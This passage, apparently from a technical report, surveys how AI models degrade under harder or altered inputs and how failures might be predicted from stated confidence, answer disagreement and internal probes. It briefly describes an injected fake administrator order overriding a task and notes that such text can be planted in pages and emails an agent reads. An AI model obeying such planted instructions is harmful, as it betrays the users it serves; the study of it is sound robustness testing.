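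The test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues comes closest to this. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at around 8 disks even when it started from a known position and had to produce only a few moves, which suggests that working out those moves was too hard. MAKER, however, completed 20 disks by asking for one move per call and taking votes. The two systems used different models and prompts, but together the results suggest that difficulty depends much more on how much of the puzzle the model has to work out in one call than on the length of the whole solution.

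The right remedy depends on whether the model is making occasional slips or the task is too large for it to track. Checks and votes can remove slips. If the task is too large, the operator has to reduce how much each call must track, by splitting the task or by keeping the state in a database or program that the agent can query.

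## Decline under unfamiliar, corrupted or very long inputs

Changing the input can also make a task harder, even if the task itself doesn't grow. A photograph of a dog needs the same label in fog as in sunshine, and a question about one contract has the same answer whether the model is given only that contract or a thousand other pages with it. Robustness studies keep the task the same and vary the input's noise, wording, length or surrounding material. Such a change can be a distribution shift, and it is also a load variable if researchers can increase it in steps.

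### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, was for years the standard test of image recognition. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a stress test from it called ImageNet-C, in which a program corrupts each test photograph at five levels of severity. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), lists 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital faults, for a total of 75 corruptions. Models must not be trained on the corruptions, so that the damage is new to them.

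Average accuracy on ImageNet-C usually falls by a moderate amount at each level, without a sudden collapse. This may not mean that models degrade gracefully. The designers chose the levels, as Utsho and colleagues did for their puzzles, so the steps may not be equal, and an average over 15 types of corruption can hide a sharp fall in one of them. *SwordBench* (2026) reports results by type for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Gaussian noise visibly lowered its accuracy from level 3, and shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) from level 4. The study left out level 5 because the damage often hid the object, and failure on such a picture is not a sign of brittleness.

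Many real shifts in input have no severity scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used an extended ImageNet-C with 19 types of corruption alongside ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. These renditions don't correspond to severity levels of a corrupted photograph, so accuracy on ImageNet-R is a single measurement that can't show whether a model would decline gradually or suddenly as images become less like photographs.

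### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data and found that the two were strongly correlated. The pattern held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of very small pictures), satellite images, wildlife photographs, and a synthetic task of estimating how an object is positioned. It also held across model designs, training set sizes and training times.

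Their candidate explanation assumes data with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. In a simple version with two classes, a model's accuracy is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of noise standard deviations between a class's average score and the decision threshold. If a shift multiplies the noise by c in every direction, each model's accuracy becomes Φ(z/c).

| Noise multiplier c | Weaker model | Stronger model |
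|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 79% | 88% |
| 4 | 66% | 72% |

Both models sink steadily toward 50%, which is chance, and the stronger one stays ahead. This is about as orderly as decline can be.

The correlation helps a buyer choose between models, but it compares them at one fixed shift, so it doesn't provide a success curve. All the models could lose 40 points at the same level of shift and still lie on a line.

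Miller and colleagues themselves reported some exceptions to this correlation. It was weaker for some of the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with smaller images, and for Camelyon17, a dataset for classifying tissue samples. The Gaussian account offers a possible reason. If a shift adds noise in only a few directions, a model that relies on those directions loses far more accuracy than one that doesn't, even if the two are equally accurate on familiar data.

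### Shortcuts

AI models commonly rely on spurious correlations. For example, a classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, because grass predicts cows well in the training pictures. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb among the known cases, and notes that average accuracy may be high while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptably low.

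Suppose a classifier recognizes 99% of cows on grass and 20% of cows on beaches. If 5% of the pictures show beaches, its overall accuracy is about 95%, and it falls by about 0.8 points for each extra percentage point of beach pictures. A dashboard would show a gradual decline as beach pictures became more common, even though the classifier had been far outside its competence envelope on beach pictures from the start.

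Follow-up work suggests that shortcuts cause the disorderly decline. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without the correct labels. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups carried strong spurious correlations. *ODP-Bench* then split PACS, another image dataset, by category into subgroups without strong spurious correlations, and the methods no longer failed. Averaged over five methods, the rank correlation with true accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category.

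Training on counterexamples helps, but it can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small models that take pictures and text, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on sets with a growing share of pictures in which a shortcut misleads. Both models improved on kinds of shortcut that were not in the training sets, but got worse on ordinary pictures, where the shortcut would have given the right answer. A company that retrains a model after a failure should therefore also retest the cases the model used to get right.

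### Small changes chosen to do harm

Fog and sensor noise corrupt images by accident, but in 2013 researchers showed that someone can also deliberately make an image classifier fail with a change too slight for a person to notice. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and the classifier is often as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one.

A linear classifier shows how a small targeted change can flip a label even though average accuracy declines smoothly. It gives a picture the score w·x, where x is the vector of d pixel values and w is a weight vector of length 1, and chooses the label by whether the score is above zero. If a picture has a positive score and lies at distance m from the boundary, a change of length r aimed straight at the boundary lowers the score by r, so the label flips as soon as r exceeds m. A change of the same length in a random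 direction mostly moves the picture parallel to the boundary and shifts the score with a standard deviation of only r/√d, so the label survives with probability Φ(m√d/r). A color picture of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388.

| Length of the change, as a multiple of m | Label survives a random change | Label survives the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost always | always |
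| 1.1 | almost always | never |
| 200 | 97% | never |
| 388 | 84% | never |
| 1,000 | 65% | never |

The two right-hand columns describe the same picture and the same classifier. The average case declines smoothly over a huge range, while the worst case drops abruptly at the very start of that range. A chosen change of length 2m moves the score as far below zero as it was above, which explains the confident wrong answer. Real networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly close to a given picture, so the example captures a good part of what happens.

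The relevant column depends on where the inputs come from. A fraudster with a copy of the model, or with enough attempts, can search for the change to an input that does the most damage, whereas changes caused by weather aren't chosen to make the model fail. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand a fraudster.

The example also shows why distance in input space is a poor measure of distance from the boundary, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. The same is true of text. If a problem states that 15 of the 20 pupils in a class play football, changing "15" to "25" alters only one character, but the problem no longer has a sensible answer. Paraphrasing the whole problem would change most of the characters without affecting the answer.

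### Very long inputs

Input length is the easiest kind of load to increase, and some language models now accept a million tokens. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *ATLAS* at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. The tasks included finding scattered items, combining facts, tracing links through a network, answering questions from documents, learning a classification from examples, understanding code and recalling long conversations. Most tasks had about 100 questions at each length. The overall score is a harmonic mean of three groups of tasks, so a low score in one group reduces it sharply.

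Up to 128K, most models lost about the same number of points each time the input length doubled. Beyond 128K, the models' scores diverged, and Huang and colleagues name five models as examples.

| Group | Model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Lost 5 to 15 points between 128K and 1M |
| Sharp | GLM-4.7, without extended reasoning | 30.1 at 128K, 7.0 at 256K, 5.8 at 1M |
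| Sharp | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.4 at 128K, 54.4 at 256K |

The gradual group lost at most about 5 points on average each time the input length doubled, while GLM-4.7 lost 23 points in a single doubling. For the other 21 models, the published tables give only scores averaged over a range of lengths. DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B lost more than a third of their score when the range grew from 128K to 1M, but these averages can't show whether the decline was sudden or gradual. The panel predates GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models.

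Some of the sharp falls may have occurred because the test software cut out the middle of any text longer than a model's advertised context. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores beyond 128K reflect both this truncation and real weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 200,000 tokens, so at 256K it would have lost more than a fifth of the text. If a question needs eight facts scattered at random, all eight remain after such a cut only about 14% of the time. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, accepts longer inputs and is in the group that declined gradually.

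A model's limit on input length is abrupt but easy to foresee, because software can count a text's tokens before sending it. An operator should split or refuse a text that doesn't fit. If the text is cut short instead, the model may well treat what remains as the complete text.

Truncation can't fully explain the decline, because the same model can do well on one task and fail on another at the same lengths. On inputs of up to 1M tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples. Its score for finding scattered items was 88 on inputs of up to 128K tokens and 47 over the full range, which implies an average of about 42 beyond 128K. Across the models tested, scores fell most for finding items and answering questions from documents, and least for code. Models that reason at length before answering tended to lose less, though they differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning.

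Testing only at 128K would have taken less compute and reproduced the full ranking of the 26 models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But it would have missed the split, because scores at 128K can't reveal a sharp drop at 256K. As with accuracy on the line, an orderly ranking of models is little help in predicting where any one of them will fail.

### The same mathematics under other names

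Rewording a problem barely changes its length or its answer. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) took 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and made four equivalent versions of each by renaming the variables. A radius r might become "radius", the unrelated word "monument", the misleading "perimeterlength" or the meaningless "qzxwvtnp". A fifth version was a different problem, with the same proof plan but a new setting and answer. The researchers tested 18 models on the original problems and all five variants.

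| Model | Original | Helpful names | Meaningless names | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

No model had a net loss of more than 5.6 points from any renaming. After renaming, a model failed about a third of the problems it had solved in their original form, but it also solved some it had failed before. Much of this change is ordinary variation between runs. When four of the models retried some of the renamed problems they had failed, without help, they solved 23% to 27% of them. The net loss is therefore the safer measure of renaming's effect.

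Hao and colleagues also separated giving up from going astray. They counted a failure as giving up if the answer had fewer than 200 characters, or less than a quarter of the length of the model's own correct solution to the original problem. Giving up was uncommon by this measure, accounting for less than 10% of failures in 58 of the 72 combinations of model and renaming. The main exceptions were Claude Opus 4, with 63% under misleading names, and Grok 4, with 35% under unrelated words. Length is a crude test, since a short answer may also be a real attempt. The distinction still matters for detecting failures, because a program can flag a two-line answer more easily than one that has gone astray but looks like any other proof.

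Some of these failures were recoverable. When the prompt included the opening of an expert's solution, the four models solved 35% to 44% of the renamed problems on the second attempt. Giving a model the opening of its own earlier solution, which had led to a correct answer under the old names, did not clearly help. The models seem to have lacked a good approach more than a reminder of what the symbols meant.

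The new settings lowered scores more, by about 10 points on average, but many of these problems were also harder. An AI judge that did not know which version was the original rated 487 of the rewrites harder and 537 equally hard. On the equally hard ones, the average loss was 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 to 2.0 for the renamings. So difficulty explains much of the fall, and trouble carrying a plan into a new setting explains a smaller part. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still lost 12 points with meaningless names and 24 with new settings, though these figures are rough because they come from only 100 problems.

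### Conflicting instructions and questions without an answer

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied a severity scale like ImageNet-C's to text. Golsefid altered 100 school arithmetic problems to produce 4,473 versions at five severity levels. Six kinds of change preserved the answer, and a seventh made the question unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. Golsefid defined a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The table gives the collapse point for the six answer-preserving changes.

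| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Misspellings and other noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Padding | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

These models are older and mostly small, and the relative threshold makes the weakest look better than they are. Phi-4 mini counts as intact above 58%, whereas o4-mini has to stay above 78%. The more general finding is that a model has no single robustness level. GPT-4o mini, for example, failed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences but withstood the heaviest paraphrasing.

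The size of a change again predicted little about how much harm it did. Conflicting instructions altered relatively little of the text, yet they harmed the two stronger models more than any other answer-preserving change. o4-mini scored 87% on conflicting instructions and 97% to 99% on the other five kinds of change, with larger alterations given more weight. At the highest level of alteration, the added text imitated an administrator's order to override the task. Strangers can put such text in the web pages and emails that an agent reads.

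Averaged over all seven kinds of change, accuracy held up fairly well through level 4, then fell at level 5 to 65% for o4-mini and 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This apparent sudden drop comes largely from the unanswerable questions, whose "levels" are five different types of question in an order Golsefid chose.

| Level | Why the question has no answer | Questions on which models recognized this |
|---|---|---|
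| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| 2 | It cites fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | It concerns something invented | 33–67% |
| 5 | Its premise is impossible | 7–8%; Phi-4 mini 47% |

If questions with impossible premises had been level 1, the same answers would have produced a curve that starts low and then rises. The weakness is still real and serious. On these questions, three of the four models nearly always did the arithmetic and returned a number, and the strongest of them did no better than GPT-4o mini. The exact percentages are less certain because GPT-4o mini graded all the responses, including its own.

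### One added example

Users often add a few solved examples to a prompt to show a model what they want. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) tested how this affects vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The test covered 11 open models, with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters, and four commercial ones. The models had to sort pictures into four categories, so guessing would score 25%. Each question followed 0 to 64 other pictures with correct labels.

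Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, had these results on everyday pictures such as airplanes and cats:

| Labeled examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 43% | 61% | 44% | 38% |

The first example caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in score in Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, averaged over three sets of pictures. A single example takes up very little of the context, so counting tokens would not have predicted the drop. The usual logarithmic axis would also hide it, because such an axis cannot show zero. Someone who tested 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 examples would see a mediocre model that declines a little, and would miss its 94% score with no examples.

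The cause appears to be copying. With one example in the prompt, 83% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers repeated that example's label. The four categories were equally common, so repeating the label could be right for at most 25% of the pictures. The other 17% of answers could add at most 17 points, for a ceiling of 42%, almost exactly the accuracy Rostami measured. Giving the examples wrong labels made little difference, which fits the model responding more to the presence of an example than to its content.

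Two SmolVLM models failed differently. Their performance barely dropped with the first example, then declined as more of their answers were not valid labels. This failure is easier to detect because it is gradual and software can check for invalid labels. Qwen2-VL-2B always answered with valid labels.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, stayed at 96%, and unlike the open models that collapsed, it could learn made-up labels from the examples. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Llama 3.2 11B fell from 84% to 24%. Three of the four commercial models were robust, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered. That result comes from one run with at most 40 questions. The drop is too large to be chance, but formatting may have contributed, because the commercial models tended to answer at length and Rostami used a stricter one-word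 prompt only in the test with made-up labels. In that test, all four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, learned the labels from the examples.

Rostami also repaired the collapse with a small trainable add-on at the connector, the part of Qwen2-VL-2B that passes picture information to the language model. The add-on restored accuracy on a set of simple shapes to about 99% and raised accuracy with made-up labels from 39% to 91%. Add-ons in earlier layers of the language model also worked, but one of similar size in the last third lowered accuracy with made-up labels to 8%, well below chance.

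## Predicting failure before the model starts

A model working beyond the limit of its competence often still produces answers in the usual form, as Qwen2-VL-2B did when it copied labels from its examples. An operator who could predict such failures before the model started could split the task, or give it to a stronger model or a person. Researchers have tried to predict them from four signals.

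| Signal | Input | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | A percentage the model writes before it attempts the task | Comparison of the percentages with actual results | The percentages are usually too high |
| Disagreement | Several answers to the same question | How widely the answers vary | The model may give the same wrong answer every time |
| Probe | The numbers inside the network after it has read the question | A weighted sum, fitted to past successes and failures | Accuracy drops on new kinds of question |
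| Distance | A numerical summary of the task's text or image | How far it lies from familiar inputs | Hard tasks can look familiar and easy ones strange |

Disagreement requires the model to answer first, so this check can come before anyone relies on an answer but not before the model starts.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Each of these signals yields a score, and a score can rank tasks well even if its probabilities are far off. Suppose a model predicts a 95% chance of success on each of 40 tasks and solves 30 of them. It predicts an 80% chance on each of another 60 and solves 6.

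The model's average forecast is an 86% chance of success, but it solves 36% of the tasks. Its forecasts still separate successes from failures well. Pairing each of the 36 successes with each of the 64 failures gives 2,304 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 1,620 of them, and the forecasts tie in 624. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.84.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the gap between forecast and success rate in each group of tasks with similar forecasts, averaged with each group weighted by its size. Here the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.50. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

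| Forecasts | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80%, as stated | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 75% and 10%, corrected from past results | 0.84 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 36% for every task | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |

An operator with a record of past results can easily correct miscalibrated forecasts by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed for it. This doesn't help if the model gives every task the same forecast, because the corrected forecasts will also be identical. Poor discrimination is therefore a more serious fault than poor calibration, as long as the tasks stay the same.

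### Asking the model

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models did improve with each step up in capability, though most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its forecast.

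In the next experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Half the contracts were beyond the model, so an overconfident model that accepted all of them would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. The models saw how their earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

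Sonnet's forecasts did not get better at separating good contracts from bad ones. But declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the forecasts must already have contained useful information, which Sonnet began to use once it became more cautious. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own forecasts, and that their losses came from forecasts that were too high.

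In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models fixed bugs in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new forecast after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) found the same bias in newer agents. The study compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. Overconfidence here is the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points.

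| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success, harder benchmark | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models had lower success rates on the harder benchmark, and they lowered their forecasts by most of that difference. Most of their overconfidence was already present on the easier tasks.

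The forecasts were still poor guides to single tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success on a task about login tokens for a web connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. An operator who already knew each model's average success rate would have done better than these raw forecasts by using that average for every task, which would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and about 0.25 for the other two.

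Even some of the strongest models of late 2025 were poor at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 difficult software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. Before each attempt, another copy of the same model inspected the code without running it and predicted the result.

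| Model | Success rate | AUROC of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 |

With only 100 tasks, even the two better scores could be due to chance. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they differed too little to rank the tasks well.

Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT-5.2-Codex rate finished work, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.42. Fitting a logistic curve to past results cut this to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.58, which rescaling cannot change. Because the ratings barely separated successes from failures, well-calibrated forecasts all lie close to the average success rate of 35% and give a reviewer little help in choosing which work to check.

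None of these tests included GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models. Training may also improve forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on real task outcomes turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early sign of success or failure.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model can make a useful forecast without knowing anything about itself, by judging how hard a task is for AI in general. The contracts experiment could not distinguish this general judgment from self-knowledge, because Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could have scored perfectly by knowing only which tasks are hard for AI models in general.

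Blandfort and Pawar (September 2026) tested this directly in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, one of capability and eight of behaviors such as bias, lying and giving in to a user's objections. They then compared several ways of predicting the results. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Average of nine evaluations | Capability |
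|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. Self-knowledge could add little on capability because the models mostly did poorly in the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. An operator can therefore learn more from other models' results on similar work than from asking the model.

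That advice applies to whole subjects, where results average over many questions. On a single task near the boundary, models can differ completely, as GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B did on the login task. An accurate forecast there required knowledge of Qwen3.5-9B's own abilities, which the model's forecast did not show.

### Scoring agents for predictability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed 12 measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They applied these measures to 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, each five times. The measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

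| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 − ECE | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination | AUROC | Generally better on τ-bench; no clear gain on GAIA, and worse for some of the newest models |
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | High for most models under tool faults and changed data formats; varied widely under reworded instructions |

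The agents rated their confidence after finishing, so these ratings are not forecasts. They still show that calibration can improve for years while discrimination does not. Developers who report only calibration would give a misleading picture of how well their agents recognize failure.

Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall predictability score. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76. One that solves 95% and always reports 95% scores 0.95, although it is no better at identifying its failures. The score therefore rises with accuracy, even though the researchers wanted their measures to be independent of it. Outcome consistency also needs careful interpretation, because an agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect 1 for that task, while one that succeeds in four of the five gets 0.36.

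Faulty grading can also make agents look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence is counted as overconfident. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Grading errors may also explain some of the overconfidence in other benchmarks.

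### Disagreement among repeated answers

An operator who doesn't trust a model's stated confidence can ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. A common measure is semantic entropy. Software groups answers that mean the same thing and computes H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

| Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 12 every time | 0 |
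| 15 every time | 0 |
| 12 five times, 15 three times, 18 twice | 1.03 |

A model that always answers 15 gets the same score as one that is always right. More samples don't help, because they only repeat the error.

Entropy is worse at separating wrong answers from correct ones when more of the wrong answers are consistent across runs. Suppose correct answers are always unanimous, and so is a share f of the wrong ones. A wrong answer then has higher entropy than a correct one with probability 1 − f and ties with it otherwise, so the AUROC is 1 − f/2. If half of the failures are consistent, the AUROC is 0.75, and no threshold can catch more than half of the failures without flagging every answer. A cause that is the same in each run, such as a shortcut learned in training or an impossible premise like those in Golsefid's questions, is likely to produce consistent errors.

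Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from variation between runs. They used the decomposition error = bias² + variance, where bias is the consistent part. If an agent's code passes a software test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, made up of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). An agent that passes in 3 of 10 runs has an error of 0.70, of which 0.49 is bias² and 0.21 is variance. An agent that never passes has no variance, so comparing its runs would not reveal the failure.

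Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among runs on the same question, the longer ones also varied more, with similar accuracy, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

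Disagreement should therefore reveal a larger share of the errors on long tasks, but these tasks are also the most expensive to repeat. In METR's data, however, repeated runs of the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. Both findings can hold, because an agent can fail every time but break different parts of the program.

Different models can also make the same error. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models forecast in advance whether the attempt at each task would succeed. Their forecasts agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right.

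A threshold on entropy can do worse than flagging answers at random. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, applied one to GPT-oss-20B's mathematics answers, and it flagged 29% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model reads a question, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. By the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, the activations reflect the whole text. A linear probe turns them into a score, s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that s is positive for questions the model went on to solve and negative for the rest. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces h, but it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services seldom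 give.

Zhang and colleagues trained such probes on four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics questions held back from training, the probes separated solved from unsolved questions with 97% to 99% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Testing on held-back questions is essential because a linear rule with 4,096 activations can separate almost any set of fewer than 4,096 questions, even with random labels.

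The score also seems to reflect how near a question is to the boundary, which a count of free tokens cannot measure. Among questions the models solved, those close to the probe's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those far from it.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to make a model outline an approach instead of attempting a question it would probably fail. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this saved between 17% and 94% of the tokens otherwise spent on failed questions, depending on the model. As a result, each model left unanswered at most 4% of the questions it would have solved.

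### Does a probe read competence or difficulty?

A probe might reach this accuracy by detecting where a question comes from or how hard it looks. Zhang and colleagues compared the probe with simpler classifiers and repeated the test within single benchmarks.

| Classifier and questions | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Source benchmark only, mixed mathematics | 63–67% |
| Length, notation and other surface features, mixed mathematics | 56–72% |
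| Activations, mixed mathematics | 97–99% |
| Activations, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) only | 89–96% |
| Activations, GSM8K (school mathematics) only | 70–89% |
| Activations, LiveCodeBench (programming) only | 77–94% |

Source and surface features can't explain the result, although the probe's accuracy falls within a single benchmark, especially GSM8K. The researchers attribute the drop on GSM8K to the models failing few of its questions, which gave the probe little to learn from. They suggest that a programming task's difficulty often becomes clear only once work on it begins.

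None of these controls rules out the possibility that the probe measures how hard a question is for AI models in general. A stronger test would use questions that one model solves and another fails. If each model's probe predicted that model's result on those questions, the probes would be detecting something specific to each model.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on Humanity's Last Exam and applied them to GSM8K and the AIME competition. The probes flagged 90% to 100% of the questions the models failed. But a probe that flagged every question would score 100%, and the researchers don't report what share of solved questions the probes flagged in this test, so the result is not evidence that the probes transfer.

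*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stricter test using Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on nine sets of medical questions and five of reading comprehension, in which the model receives a passage containing the answer. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting errors before the model writes the first word of its answer.

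| Training data for the probe | Medical questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| One other collection of the same kind | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| All the other collections of the same kind | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| The same, using the best 250 of 2,560 activations | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Pooling several sources made up for the loss from moving to a new collection, and a smaller probe did even better. Probes using just 250 randomly chosen activations scored 0.68 and 0.79, so most of the improvement came from making the probe less able to fit quirks of its training data. But probes trained on one kind of task and tested on the other scored about 0.5, no better than chance. At least in this small model, the probes had learned something specific to a kind of task rather than a general signal of competence.

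One reason for poor transfer may be that probes learn shortcuts, such as the typical length of a wrong answer in a particular dataset. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) removed such clues from probes that read finished answers. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to recognize whether that word was right. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not rely on length or style alone. With Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on its own dataset to 0.54 on questions about obscure subjects, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Across three small models, the new probe beat the ordinary one in five of six transfers, though it also read a different token, which may account for part of the gain.

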